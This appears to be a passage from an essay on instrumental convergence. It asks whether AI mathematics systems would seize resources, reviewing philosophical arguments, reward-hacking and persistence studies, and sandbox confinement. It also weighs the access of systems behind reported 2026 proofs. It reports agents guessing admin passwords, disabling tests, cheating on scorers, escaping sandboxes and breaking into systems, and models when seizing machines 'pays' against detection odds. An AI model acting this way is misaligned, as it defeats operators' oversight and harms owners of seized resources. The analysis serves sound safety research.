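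According to Mowshowitz, a week before the proof forecasters still expected it around 2035, and 35 days before it the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". Designers of closed loops depend on similar forecasts, because they have to judge in advance whether a system can find a flaw they missed. If forecasts of ability can be wrong by decades, a system may be able to find flaws that its designers thought were safely beyond it. Yudkowsky had less reason to be surprised by the proof. In December 2024 he told people to imagine how they would feel on hearing that an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, since they would predictably hear the news eventually.

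All of this concerns capability. Uranium has no goals, so the danger in Yudkowsky's comparison comes from what the material can do and who has it. If he is right, some system may soon be able to break a checker or a sandbox that looks sound today. That doesn't show that the system behind the proof wanted more computers or would have taken them. Someone could accept the whole argument about capability and still worry mainly about what people will build with such systems.

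### A search that knows nothing outside the proof

AlphaProof searches only over proof steps, so no sequence of its tactics is a plan to acquire a data centre, however long the search runs. If "capable" means good at proving theorems, AlphaProof is a counterexample to the claim that any capable enough system would find a way out of its loop.

A search can still find a fault by chance, without understanding it. If a malformed proof happens to make the checker return a pass, the search will count it as a success, and training may make similar attempts more common. Although luck is a good explanation for a false pass, it is a poor one for a takeover, because a takeover might involve finding a password, renting machines and hiding the bill, with no sign of progress from the checker at any step.

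The argument about ignorance does not help with general-purpose models such as Claude, because their goals and what they can access are what matter.

### Does having a goal lead to seeking resources?

Gallow doubts that a superintelligence with unknown goals would probably seek resources. One of his examples is an agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi and has to choose between continuing and pausing to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow says we shouldn't rule out that it would rather keep calculating.

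He also has a proof. Let $D(W)$ be how strongly the agent desires a possible world $W$, and let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of that world if the agent chooses act $A$. Its preference between acts $A$ and $B$ depends on whether

$$Z = \sum_W D(W)\,\bigl[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\bigr]$$

is positive or negative. Gallow draws the desires independently, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. The terms in square brackets add up to zero, so the average cancels out, and $Z$ is as likely to be positive as negative. For any two acts, then, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one act is a takeover and the other is a dance.

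A critic of an early draft objected that this compares the wrong things. Suppose an agent has a hundred plans. One is simply to calculate, and the other ninety-nine all begin by acquiring a computer but differ after that. If the plans are otherwise alike, calculating is as likely as not to be better than any given one of the others, but it has only a one in a hundred chance of being the best of them all. The agent will therefore probably start by acquiring the computer.

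Gallow answered that a later part of the paper covers decisions made in several steps, and that part does include a case much like the critic's. An agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With random desires it will very probably wait on the first day, because most prizes come later. Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards power or survival. He argues that other people force decisions on an agent, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. And if surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, while the safe option ends the game, the bias favours playing. He thinks the objection should be to how he spreads probability over desires, and he asked his critic which distribution to use instead.

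The critic seems right that even odds between pairs of plans settle little, and Gallow seems right that nobody has shown that gathering resources generally resembles waiting for a better prize. But Minsky's agent wants one theorem proved, rather than having random desires, and another computer would clearly help with that. Turner and colleagues' theorems count reshuffled reward functions, and Thorstad similarly points out that an agent maximises the values it has, not reshuffled versions of them. So Gallow's result mainly threatens the broader claim that people can predict resource-seeking without knowing what a system wants.

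Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He strengthens the result that a larger set of options is never worse. If one position improves on another in every direction, he argues, practically any agent with preferences will choose it and will accept some risk to get it. All-purpose resources such as money and computing power come close to providing this kind of improvement, though he grants that treating them this way takes a lot of idealising.

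How much risk depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose an agent cares only about proving a theorem, and has a 10% chance with the hardware it was given and a 60% chance if it seizes more. If anyone catches it, it loses all chance of a proof. Writing $r$ for the probability of getting caught, seizing hardware is worth it when

$$0.6\,(1-r) > 0.1,$$

that is, when $r$ is below about 83%. If the agent already has a 95% chance, and more hardware would raise that to 99%, it should try only when $r$ is below about 4%. A single-minded agent would be reckless about a problem beyond its reach and quite cautious about one within it.

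In another of Tarsney's examples, an agent's goal determines which of two options gives it more power. There are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because it can rule out the disaster. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. A system that wants only a proof is the second kind of agent, so it would want whatever makes a proof more likely.

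In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Acquiring one extra computer makes a proof more likely than acquiring none, but less likely than acquiring ten, so whether it promotes the proof depends on which alternative it is compared with. For Minsky's agent, the natural comparison is with its best alternative, which may just be doing more mathematics.

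Thorstad mainly disputes the premise that nothing else the system wants will hold it back. The scenario needs a system that badly undervalues people's control over their future, or wants something else so strongly that nothing outweighs it. Thorstad points out that a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but would hardly disempower humanity over it. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

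His test is fairly weak evidence about conduct. The question explicitly describes the atrocity, whereas a system partway through a long task might only have to decide whether to use a password it had found. Still, Thorstad is right that language models learn a good deal of ordinary morality along with their other knowledge, and Minsky's agent has none. Tarsney argues that if people know nothing about an agent's values, they should think it no more likely to dislike power than to like it. But people know something about how developers train language models, so they aren't completely ignorant of the models' values.

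Another dispute is whether a rational agent will keep its goal. This matters to the scenario because turning a solar system into computers would take a long time, and a system that no longer had the theorem as its goal might stop halfway. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goal. In one of their examples, as simplified by a critic, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. This view has some precedent in philosophy. On one account of rationality described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who intends an end but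 not the means to it can become consistent by dropping the end.

The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides to leave the button alone. At that moment she still wants the wall painted, and she can see that it won't be. In the online discussion of the paper, another commenter used two formulas to bring out the difference. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_t$ for what the agent values at that time. Its aim might be to maximise either

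$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Bigr] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Bigr].$$

An agent that follows the left-hand formula judges the whole future by its current values, so it will resist changes to them. An agent that follows the right-hand formula would want to switch immediately to values that are very easy to satisfy. The commenter expected developers to build the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI of any other kind.

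Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a claim about which systems people will build, whereas instrumental convergence was supposed to hold for any rational agent, however alien. He also said that the paper makes no prediction about what an agent will do, and that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. The scenario survives this objection more or less intact, because a system trying to prove a theorem can have reason to acquire more hardware now even if it later drops that goal.

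### A proof without a takeover

Nobody has reported that Claude seized any computers while working on the Riemann hypothesis. That counts against the idea that a machine would need a planet's worth of hardware to prove it. It also shows that a system can be good enough to help prove the theorem without taking over the world. Minsky and Bostrom didn't deny this, since they described a takeover as something that might happen.

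The episode is a poor test of the motive. Claude isn't a single-minded theorem prover, and Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with it, guided its approach for much of the work. The proof also turned out to be within reach by ordinary means, so even a ruthless agent would have had little to gain from seizing resources. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that systems like Claude would grab resources whenever this helped them a lot. Suppose also that, if they would, there was a 5% chance that people would notice and report a grab during this project. Hearing of no such grab should lower the 50% only to about 49%.

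The lack of reports is also stronger evidence against large seizures than against small ones, because a few unauthorised hours on an idle machine could easily escape attention. And a system that is making progress on the most famous problem in mathematics may not need to take anything, because its owners have good reason to give it more computing power. A harder test would be a problem that a system can't solve with the computing power it has, when more is within reach but hasn't been offered.

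## The case that access and persistence decide the risk

AlphaProof and the OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, are both very good at mathematics. AlphaProof can only add tactics to a proof. The OpenAI model is general-purpose, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it often kept trying after it hit the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models had stopped. People who take a middle position on instrumental convergence conclude from such contrasts that a system's risk depends less on the subject it works on than on what it can access, how long it runs and how it responds when something blocks it.

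People who think access and persistence decide the risk agree with defenders of the closed loop that a system can't seize anything if it can't reach anything outside the loop. They also agree with the pessimists that mathematical ability doesn't make a system safe. But they judge the risk of escape by the particular set-up, which engineers can examine, and not by ability alone.

### Ability and access

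Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, distinguish a system's absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given whatever affordances it needed. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to get more. For a language model that can't add six-digit numbers but can browse the web, six-digit addition is a reachable capability, because the model can find an online calculator.

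Connecting a model to the internet doesn't change its absolute capabilities, but it enlarges the other two sets. Two copies of the same model can therefore pose very different risks, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI system needs affordances, intelligence and goals of its own before people could lose control of it, so removing any one of the three would remove most of that danger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* concentrates on access because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's abilities and inclinations contribute to a loss of control, whereas an operator can already list the model's permissions and withdraw some of them.

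Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested how access to tools changes a model's behavior when its instructions stay the same. They asked two language models to handle bank transfers under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger ones. In one example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000, but the same model with a transfer tool sent $1,000 twice. On ambiguously worded requests, Llama 3.1 broke the rule or tried to in 85% of cases when it had the tool, and never recommended breaking the rule without it.

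Part of that difference is automatic, since a model without a tool can't transfer anything. The more useful finding is that the model's refusals in text poorly predicted what it would do with a tool. Both models are old, so the 85% is probably weak evidence about current ones.

### Why security engineers want the boundary outside the model

Computer security researchers reach a similar position without taking a view on AI systems' goals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. A separate piece of software, the reference monitor, checks every action the model requests against a written policy (complete mediation) and rejects the forbidden ones. The policy permits only what the task needs (least privilege). The monitor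 rejects a forbidden request whether it results from an outsider's trick, a mistake or a bad goal, so engineers can build one without settling the dispute between Gallow and Tarsney.

A rule in the model's instructions can't do the same job. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the model receives such a rule through the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control, and that text can override the rule. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told the news site SC Media in July 2026 that security boundaries must be "at the infrastructure level, outside the agent's reasoning".

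A monitor outside the model may not cover every route. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping" without asking. Ping looks up an address before contacting it, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could get the agent to put stolen access keys in the address. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that firm boundaries are necessary for keeping a system to its permissions but not sufficient for safety overall. A system can still do harm with access it was granted, as happened with the wiped production database.

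Choosing which permissions to grant therefore matters as much as enforcing them. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes starting with a system's possible wrong answers, identifying the permissions a wrong answer would need to cause harm, and restricting those while leaving the system able to do its job.

### What happens after a block

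Persistence matters because limits are rarely perfect. Suppose each attempt to get round a block has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. A system that gives up after five attempts gets through about 5% of the time, and one that makes seventy attempts gets through about half the time.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied how long coding agents carry on once they are stuck. They took software bugs the agents could have fixed, then broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. In each run they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. On average, that step came between the seventh and eighth of a possible 80. Where only outside help could restore progress, 98.6% of runs reached the marked step, but about a third carried on until the budget ran out. Some agents guessed administrator passwords,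 read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

All the unsafe requests that Chen and colleagues detected came after the marked step. This is not very surprising, because most of the available steps come after it and an agent has little reason to guess a password before it knows it is locked out. The effect of giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person is more informative. With the tool, the share that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share that made unsafe requests after the marked step fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. One of the eight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool and hardly improved.

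Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, varied persistence directly. They gave agents tasks that nobody could finish without breaking a documented rule, such as shrinking a set of records to a size that required deleting some under legal hold. In one condition they told the agents to see the task through, and repeated this whenever the agents tried to stop. This raised the share of runs that broke a rule from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models, and to 68.8% in the three open-weight models. A simulated user who kept asking for the reasons for each action lowered the open-weight models' rate to 41.7%, while a user who expressed trust and told the agent to keep going left it at 65.3%.

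Finishing always required breaking a rule, so the experiment can't show how often persistent agents break rules when an honest route exists. Lee and colleagues also don't claim that persistence from a prompt is the same as persistence from training.

Agents may persist more against some blocks than others. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents in locked-down environments, runs that hit a network block had 10.5 refusals on average, against 1.4 for runs that hit a limit on the agent's privileges. The averages don't show whether the agents were looking for another way out or repeating the same download.

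### What each kind of access allows

Suppose an AI system writes programs that look for dense packings, meaning arrangements of equal circles that fill as much of a square as possible without overlapping. A scorer rates each arrangement.

If the system can read the scorer's code, it can look for a check that the programmer forgot. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated more than 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as on another set of tasks, though METR notes that the tasks with the visible scorer may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini made a cleaner comparison in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passed must have cheated. Hiding the tests brought cheating close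 to zero. A system that finds a flaw in the scorer can exploit it in its next submission, without any further access. Reading the scorer doesn't give the system more computers unless someone has left a password in the code, and even then it needs further access to use the password.

Write access to the scorer's files lets the system create a flaw instead of finding one, for instance by deleting the check for overlapping circles. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only prevented this sort of cheating, but a program could still recognise a particular test and return the answer that would pass it. Write access can also help the system gain resources. If the scorer runs with permissions that the system lacks, the system could add a line to the scorer's code that uses them to start jobs on other machines. An engineer can correct a false score by restoring the original files and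 scoring again, but restoring the files won't stop those jobs.

With a shell, or command line, the system could look through the disk for the best known packings and submit one as its own. It might also find a password for another computer. The copied packing would help with only one task, but the password could give the system new kinds of access that help with many. The system could also use the shell to run extra copies of its packing search on processors not assigned to it.

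An extendable time or computing budget mostly helps with honest searching, but it also gives the system more chances to find a flaw. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after a failure, the pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. If the operator allows extensions, taking one is part of the task. Going past the operator's limit, perhaps by editing its stored value, is resource acquisition. The extra budget is equally useful either way, so an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the system had permission.

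*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of memory across runs: stored observations, stored skills, lasting changes to the environment, and credentials that remain valid after the original job. A system that remembers a flaw in the scorer can exploit it in every later run until someone repairs the scorer. Credentials matter more for gathering resources, because they keep working after that repair until someone cancels them.

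Another agent could tell the system which invalid arrangements the scorer accepts, or lend it computing budget and permissions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers collusion between narrow systems with complementary skills, so a system that knows only about packing might benefit from a partner that knows how to break into computers. A tip about the scorer takes one short message, which is easy to miss. Borrowed computing should appear in the other agent's usage records, but someone has to check them.

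With network access, the system could download the best published packing. To do that it only has to receive information, whereas to rent computers it also has to log in, pay and upload its program. A connection that permits only downloads would in principle prevent it from renting computers but still let it copy the packing. Such a connection is hard to build. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached the wider internet through a service intended only for fetching software packages.

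People can judge results and supply resources. The system might persuade a referee that a packing is the best possible when it isn't, or persuade its operator to provide fifty more machines. Misleading the referee always defeats the purpose of the judgment, but asking the operator for machines may be reasonable if the request is honest and the operator is free to refuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns of future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that even a system that can only produce text has some influence of this kind when people rely on its recommendations.

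### A packing search with invented numbers

All the numbers here are invented. Each hour of search produces one valid packing, with a score equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the best one counts. The expected best score after $n$ hours is then

$$S(n) = 100\times\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The program has nine hours, so its expected score is 90. We assume that, before it starts, it picks the plan with the highest net expected score.

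The expected score with nineteen hours would be 95. If the budget is fixed, no action can get the program those hours, so the available gain is zero.

Now let the program extend its own budget at a charge of 0.25 points per extra hour. After $n$ hours, one more adds

$$S(n+1)-S(n) = \frac{100}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

The tenth hour adds about 0.91 points and the nineteenth about 0.26, both more than the deduction for an extra hour. The twentieth adds about 0.24, which is less. The program therefore searches for nineteen hours and loses 2.5 points to deductions, which leaves an expected score of 92.5. That is 2.5 points more than under the fixed budget, and searching longer would lower the expected score.

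Finally, suppose the program can use ninety of someone else's machines for an hour each. With 99 hours of searching, the expected score is 99. If someone catches the program and sets its score to zero with probability $r$, the expected score falls to $99(1-r)$, which beats the fixed budget's 90 when $r$ is below about 9.1%. If the program could buy extensions instead, using the machines would have to beat 92.5, which requires $r$ below about 6.6%, so a legitimate way to get more time makes taking other people's machines somewhat less attractive.

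To state the general rule, let $A$ be the set of actions the set-up makes available. Let $M$ be the set of actions the system represents, meaning that it has some description of them and some estimate of their effects. Let $V$ be the best expected score, after costs, that it can get without acting outside the task, and let $c(x)$ be what an outside action $x$ costs it, in points. The system can choose only among actions that are in both sets, and it will prefer $x$ only if $x$ leaves it with more than $V$. So in the system's own calculation an outside action pays only if

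$$x \in A \cap M \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[S \mid x] - V > c(x).$$

A system will act outside its environment only if the action is available, the system can represent it, and the gain in expected score outweighs the action's drawbacks. A system with a fixed budget and no outside access has no such action available. A program that represents only circles and squares can't plan to log in to another machine, even over an open network connection, and neither can AlphaProof, but a general-purpose language model often can.

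The risk of getting caught isn't the only downside a system may weigh. The ninety machines add at most nine points, so a system that regards unauthorised access as worse than losing nine points will leave them alone even when nobody is watching. Persistence mainly affects which actions an agent knows about and which are available to it. An agent that keeps looking may learn of actions it hadn't considered, or find a flaw that makes a new one available. Language models may not make this calculation at all, so the rule is better for showing which facts matter than for predicting what a given model will do.

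### Gaining access, and leaving it unused

Pessimists object that a system can gain access as well as receive it. Sharkey and colleagues themselves describe a very capable system that has only a terminal for communicating with researchers, but might manipulate them into connecting it to the internet. Although it could do little at first, it could eventually do much more. They add that highly capable models are more likely to be targeted by thieves and to be able to copy themselves elsewhere, so access may tend to grow with ability. If so, access and ability are hardest to separate in the most dangerous systems.

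*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers a version of this objection. It traces the 2026 escape to specific gaps in the confinement, and argues that engineers can analyse a written policy and tighten it without losing existing restrictions. This is a good reason to keep improving the confinement, but explaining past gaps is weak evidence that none remain. A full answer to the pessimists would also require estimating what a system could gain access to, beyond what its operator has granted. That estimate depends on a forecast of the system's abilities, and the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were wrong by years or decades.

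The opposite objection is that a system with no inclination to misuse access may be safe even with a lot of it. Many bookkeepers could steal from their employers, but most don't. Sharkey and colleagues call such tendencies propensities, and give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused harmful requests it could carry out. Some of the experiments support the objection. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, fewer than 4% of the blocked runs contained an unsafe request after the marked step, even without the tool for handing over to a person, although the agents had a shell and time to spare. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 92% to 1% by changing only the instructions. On another set, letting it flag the task for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9%. These effects are large, and they count against any claim that access alone decides the risk.

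A model's inclinations also depend heavily on circumstances. The one commercial model that Lee and colleagues tested broke a rule in 27.1% of runs with added pressure to finish, and in none without it. Strict instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same instructions. Sharkey and colleagues note that a single run can prove that a system is able to do something dangerous, whereas showing that it isn't inclined to requires a representative sample of the situations it might face. An operator who disconnects a network cable doesn't need that sample, but loses whatever the connection was useful for. Zhong and colleagues met the same trade-off when they hid the tests, because the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks too.

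## How closed today's mathematics systems are

Developers who want new theorems from AI face the same trade-off that Zhong and colleagues met, and Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly chosen open-world access. "Mathematics AI" covers AlphaProof, which can only add steps to a Lean proof, AlphaEvolve, which rewrites programs to raise a score, and general-purpose models that can use a command line and, in one case, work with about ten thousand other agents. General-purpose models produced the most famous results of 2026, so anyone who cites those results as evidence about closed loops needs to check what each system could access.

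### AlphaProof and later Lean provers

Among the well-known systems, AlphaProof comes nearest to a closed loop. Together with the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A timeline on Lean's website dates DeepMind's Nature paper about this to November 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes how AlphaProof extended earlier tree searches with a value network, which estimates how promising a position is, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero. Better estimates greatly reduce wasted steps in the search, but they don't add any new kind of action. AlphaProof still has no shell, web connection or other agents to consult.

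Some newer Lean provers have more access. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, which was trained to call tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Numina-Lean-Agent, which is Anthropic's Claude Code with extra tools for working in Lean, solved all 12. Lean checks the agent's proofs, but the agent has access to more than Lean because Claude Code can run commands on its user's computer. Knowing that a system is a Lean prover therefore tells us very little about its access.

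### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Until August 2026, mathematicians could prove this for only 41.6% of them. Anthropic then announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

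Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the job. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and tested their ideas against known zeros. They also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already made the discovery. Two subagents developed the central ideas, and thirteen others contributed to them. Another thirty looked for new ideas without success, thirteen checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

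So the system had a shell, other agents and at least some access to the web. Anthropic doesn't state whether the subagents could reach sites other than the archive of papers, or whether a person approved their commands. No fixed verifier steered the search. The subagents refereed one another's work, and two Anthropic mathematicians examined the result afterwards. During that review, another employee worked with Claude to write a Lean version, so Lean mainly confirmed a result the subagents had already found.

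Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped Claude get past its initial doubts, and it used a similar prompt when Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem. This is a little worrying because repeated pressure to finish doubled the share of runs that broke a rule in Lee and colleagues' experiment. But their tasks had no honest solution, whereas Claude could respond to the pressure by doing more mathematics, and it produced a related theorem instead of a false proof of the hypothesis.

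### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in August 2026 Claude produced a complete Lean proof based on a simplified version of his argument. The Lean proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked on it for eleven days in a set-up based on Claude Code and wrote about six billion tokens. They ran on an unreleased general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

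The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab research group. Prove2Me divides a proof into "cards" with one statement each, and an agent can prove a card by assuming the cards it depends on are true. For example, a card stating that $n(n+1)$ is always even might depend on a card stating that one of any two consecutive integers is even. One agent can prove the first card while another proves the second. The agents could search existing cards in ordinary English, review one another's statements and point out mistakes.

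DAPLab regards the run as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. If so, developers have a strong reason to let agents communicate, even though agents can also tell each other about flaws in the scorer. But a shared list of theorems could in principle be kept on a sealed network, without access to the open internet.

The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They also offered encouragement and sometimes told the agents what to do first. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents could browse the web. Claude's proof includes 106 files adapted from two projects led by human mathematicians, so a person or a program had fetched that code. In one published passage, an agent tries to remember what a paper by Taylor and Wiles says about the prime 5, then reconstructs the argument, which suggests that it didn't have a copy of the paper.

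Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a technical account with extracts from the agents' reasoning, reports no attempt to mislead the checker. It does mention many raised computing limits. Lean stops processing part of a proof after a set amount of computation, but each file can raise or remove its own limit. About 11,700 files set their own limits, some at 2,000 times Lean's default. Claude disclosed this about two weeks after the run, in a list of reasons why the proof would be fragile and hard to maintain.

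Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of proofs, contains only five such lines, so the agents used the option far more freely than its human contributors do. Lean allows files to raise the limit, so doing so isn't resource acquisition, and a higher limit can't make an invalid proof valid. The episode fits Tarsney's more modest version of instrumental convergence, in which nearly any agent will take an improvement that has no real downside. More computing was useful and permitted and had almost no downside, and the agents used the option thousands of times. We can infer little from this about what they would do if they had to break a rule to get more computing.

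The problems Anthropic reports are mathematical errors. One agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. About ninety minutes before the end, an agent realised it had approved a different false statement and wrote in its reasoning that it must post a correction promptly. When a person asked in the team's chat whether the theorem was now fully formalised, an agent replied that the platform had marked it proved but an independent recheck was still to come.

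This is good conduct, but in the first two cases it was also the quickest way to finish. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false lemma, so an agent that kept quiet about a false lemma would have wasted its colleagues' time. The reply in the chat is somewhat better evidence, because an exaggeration wouldn't have delayed the proof.

Claude chose most of the roughly forty extracts, mainly from important moments or where its reaction was notable. Together they make up less than one part in 100,000 of the agents' output. If 1% of all passages of that length contained an attempt to get round some restriction, forty passages drawn at random would still include no such attempt about two times in three, and these passages weren't drawn at random. The extracts can show that agents sometimes admitted mistakes, but they can't give a useful upper limit on how often agents did something worse.

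Prove2Me checks cards one at a time, so its verdict could be wrong. For instance, two cards that relied on each other could both pass without either having a real proof. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled every card outside the platform and then built the whole proof as a single project. Two external checkers accepted the result.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, in Quanta Magazine, reports that OpenAI's agents found a case where it does. Nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out friction. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof after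 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a step that also came last in the zeta work.

The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that the agents could run code and worked in groups that sent each other messages. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the Navier–Stokes work involved 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens. If the agents sent all the messages within the 88 hours, they averaged between eight and nine a second. No person could have read them as they arrived, so any supervision must have depended on software or on samples. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, but Quanta doesn't mention what network access the agents had or how OpenAI supervised them.

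OpenAI sometimes trains models for this kind of teamwork, its researcher Noam Brown said in interviews cited by Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. It trains them alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging and encourages them to reach objectives together. The article discusses the Navier–Stokes proof alongside an attack in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams and broke into another company's systems. Whatever the differences between the two set-ups, the ability to divide up a large job is useful for both proofs and break-ins.

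### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more mathematical guidance from a person. Levent Alpöge's announcement gave a timeline, summarised by Mowshowitz, that runs from 6 October to 16 November 2026. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of linked transformations, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet an expert in some of them.

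He released the proof on 20 November only as Lean code, because the machine-written draft in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Accounts from the following days cover the mathematics and the checking in some detail, but not the number of agents, the tools Claude could use or the amount of computing. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's record came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power. If an expert can't tell this from public information, outsiders can hardly work out whether Claude had any opportunity to misuse its access.

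The checking was far more open. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, certified the proof against four criteria:

- Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly.
- Alpöge's code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

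The checkers ran on an inert export, a version of the proof that cannot run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious. Nobody had claimed that they did, but the precaution meant that the verdict didn't depend on trusting Alpöge or Claude.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. Michael Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and searched them for hidden assumptions. He then ran them through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel, and neither found an error. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

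### What each system could reach

| Work | Code | Papers and web | Other agents | Time and output | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Proof steps only | None | None | Budget set by DeepMind's software | Supplying the problem |
| Zeta bound | Shell and Python | Downloaded 54 papers; wider access not stated | About 60 | A day and a half for the second attempt; 31 million tokens in all | Encouragement |
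| Fermat | Lean, in a set-up based on Claude Code | Code from two human-led projects; web access not stated | Dozens | 11 days; 6 billion tokens | Goal, priorities and encouragement |
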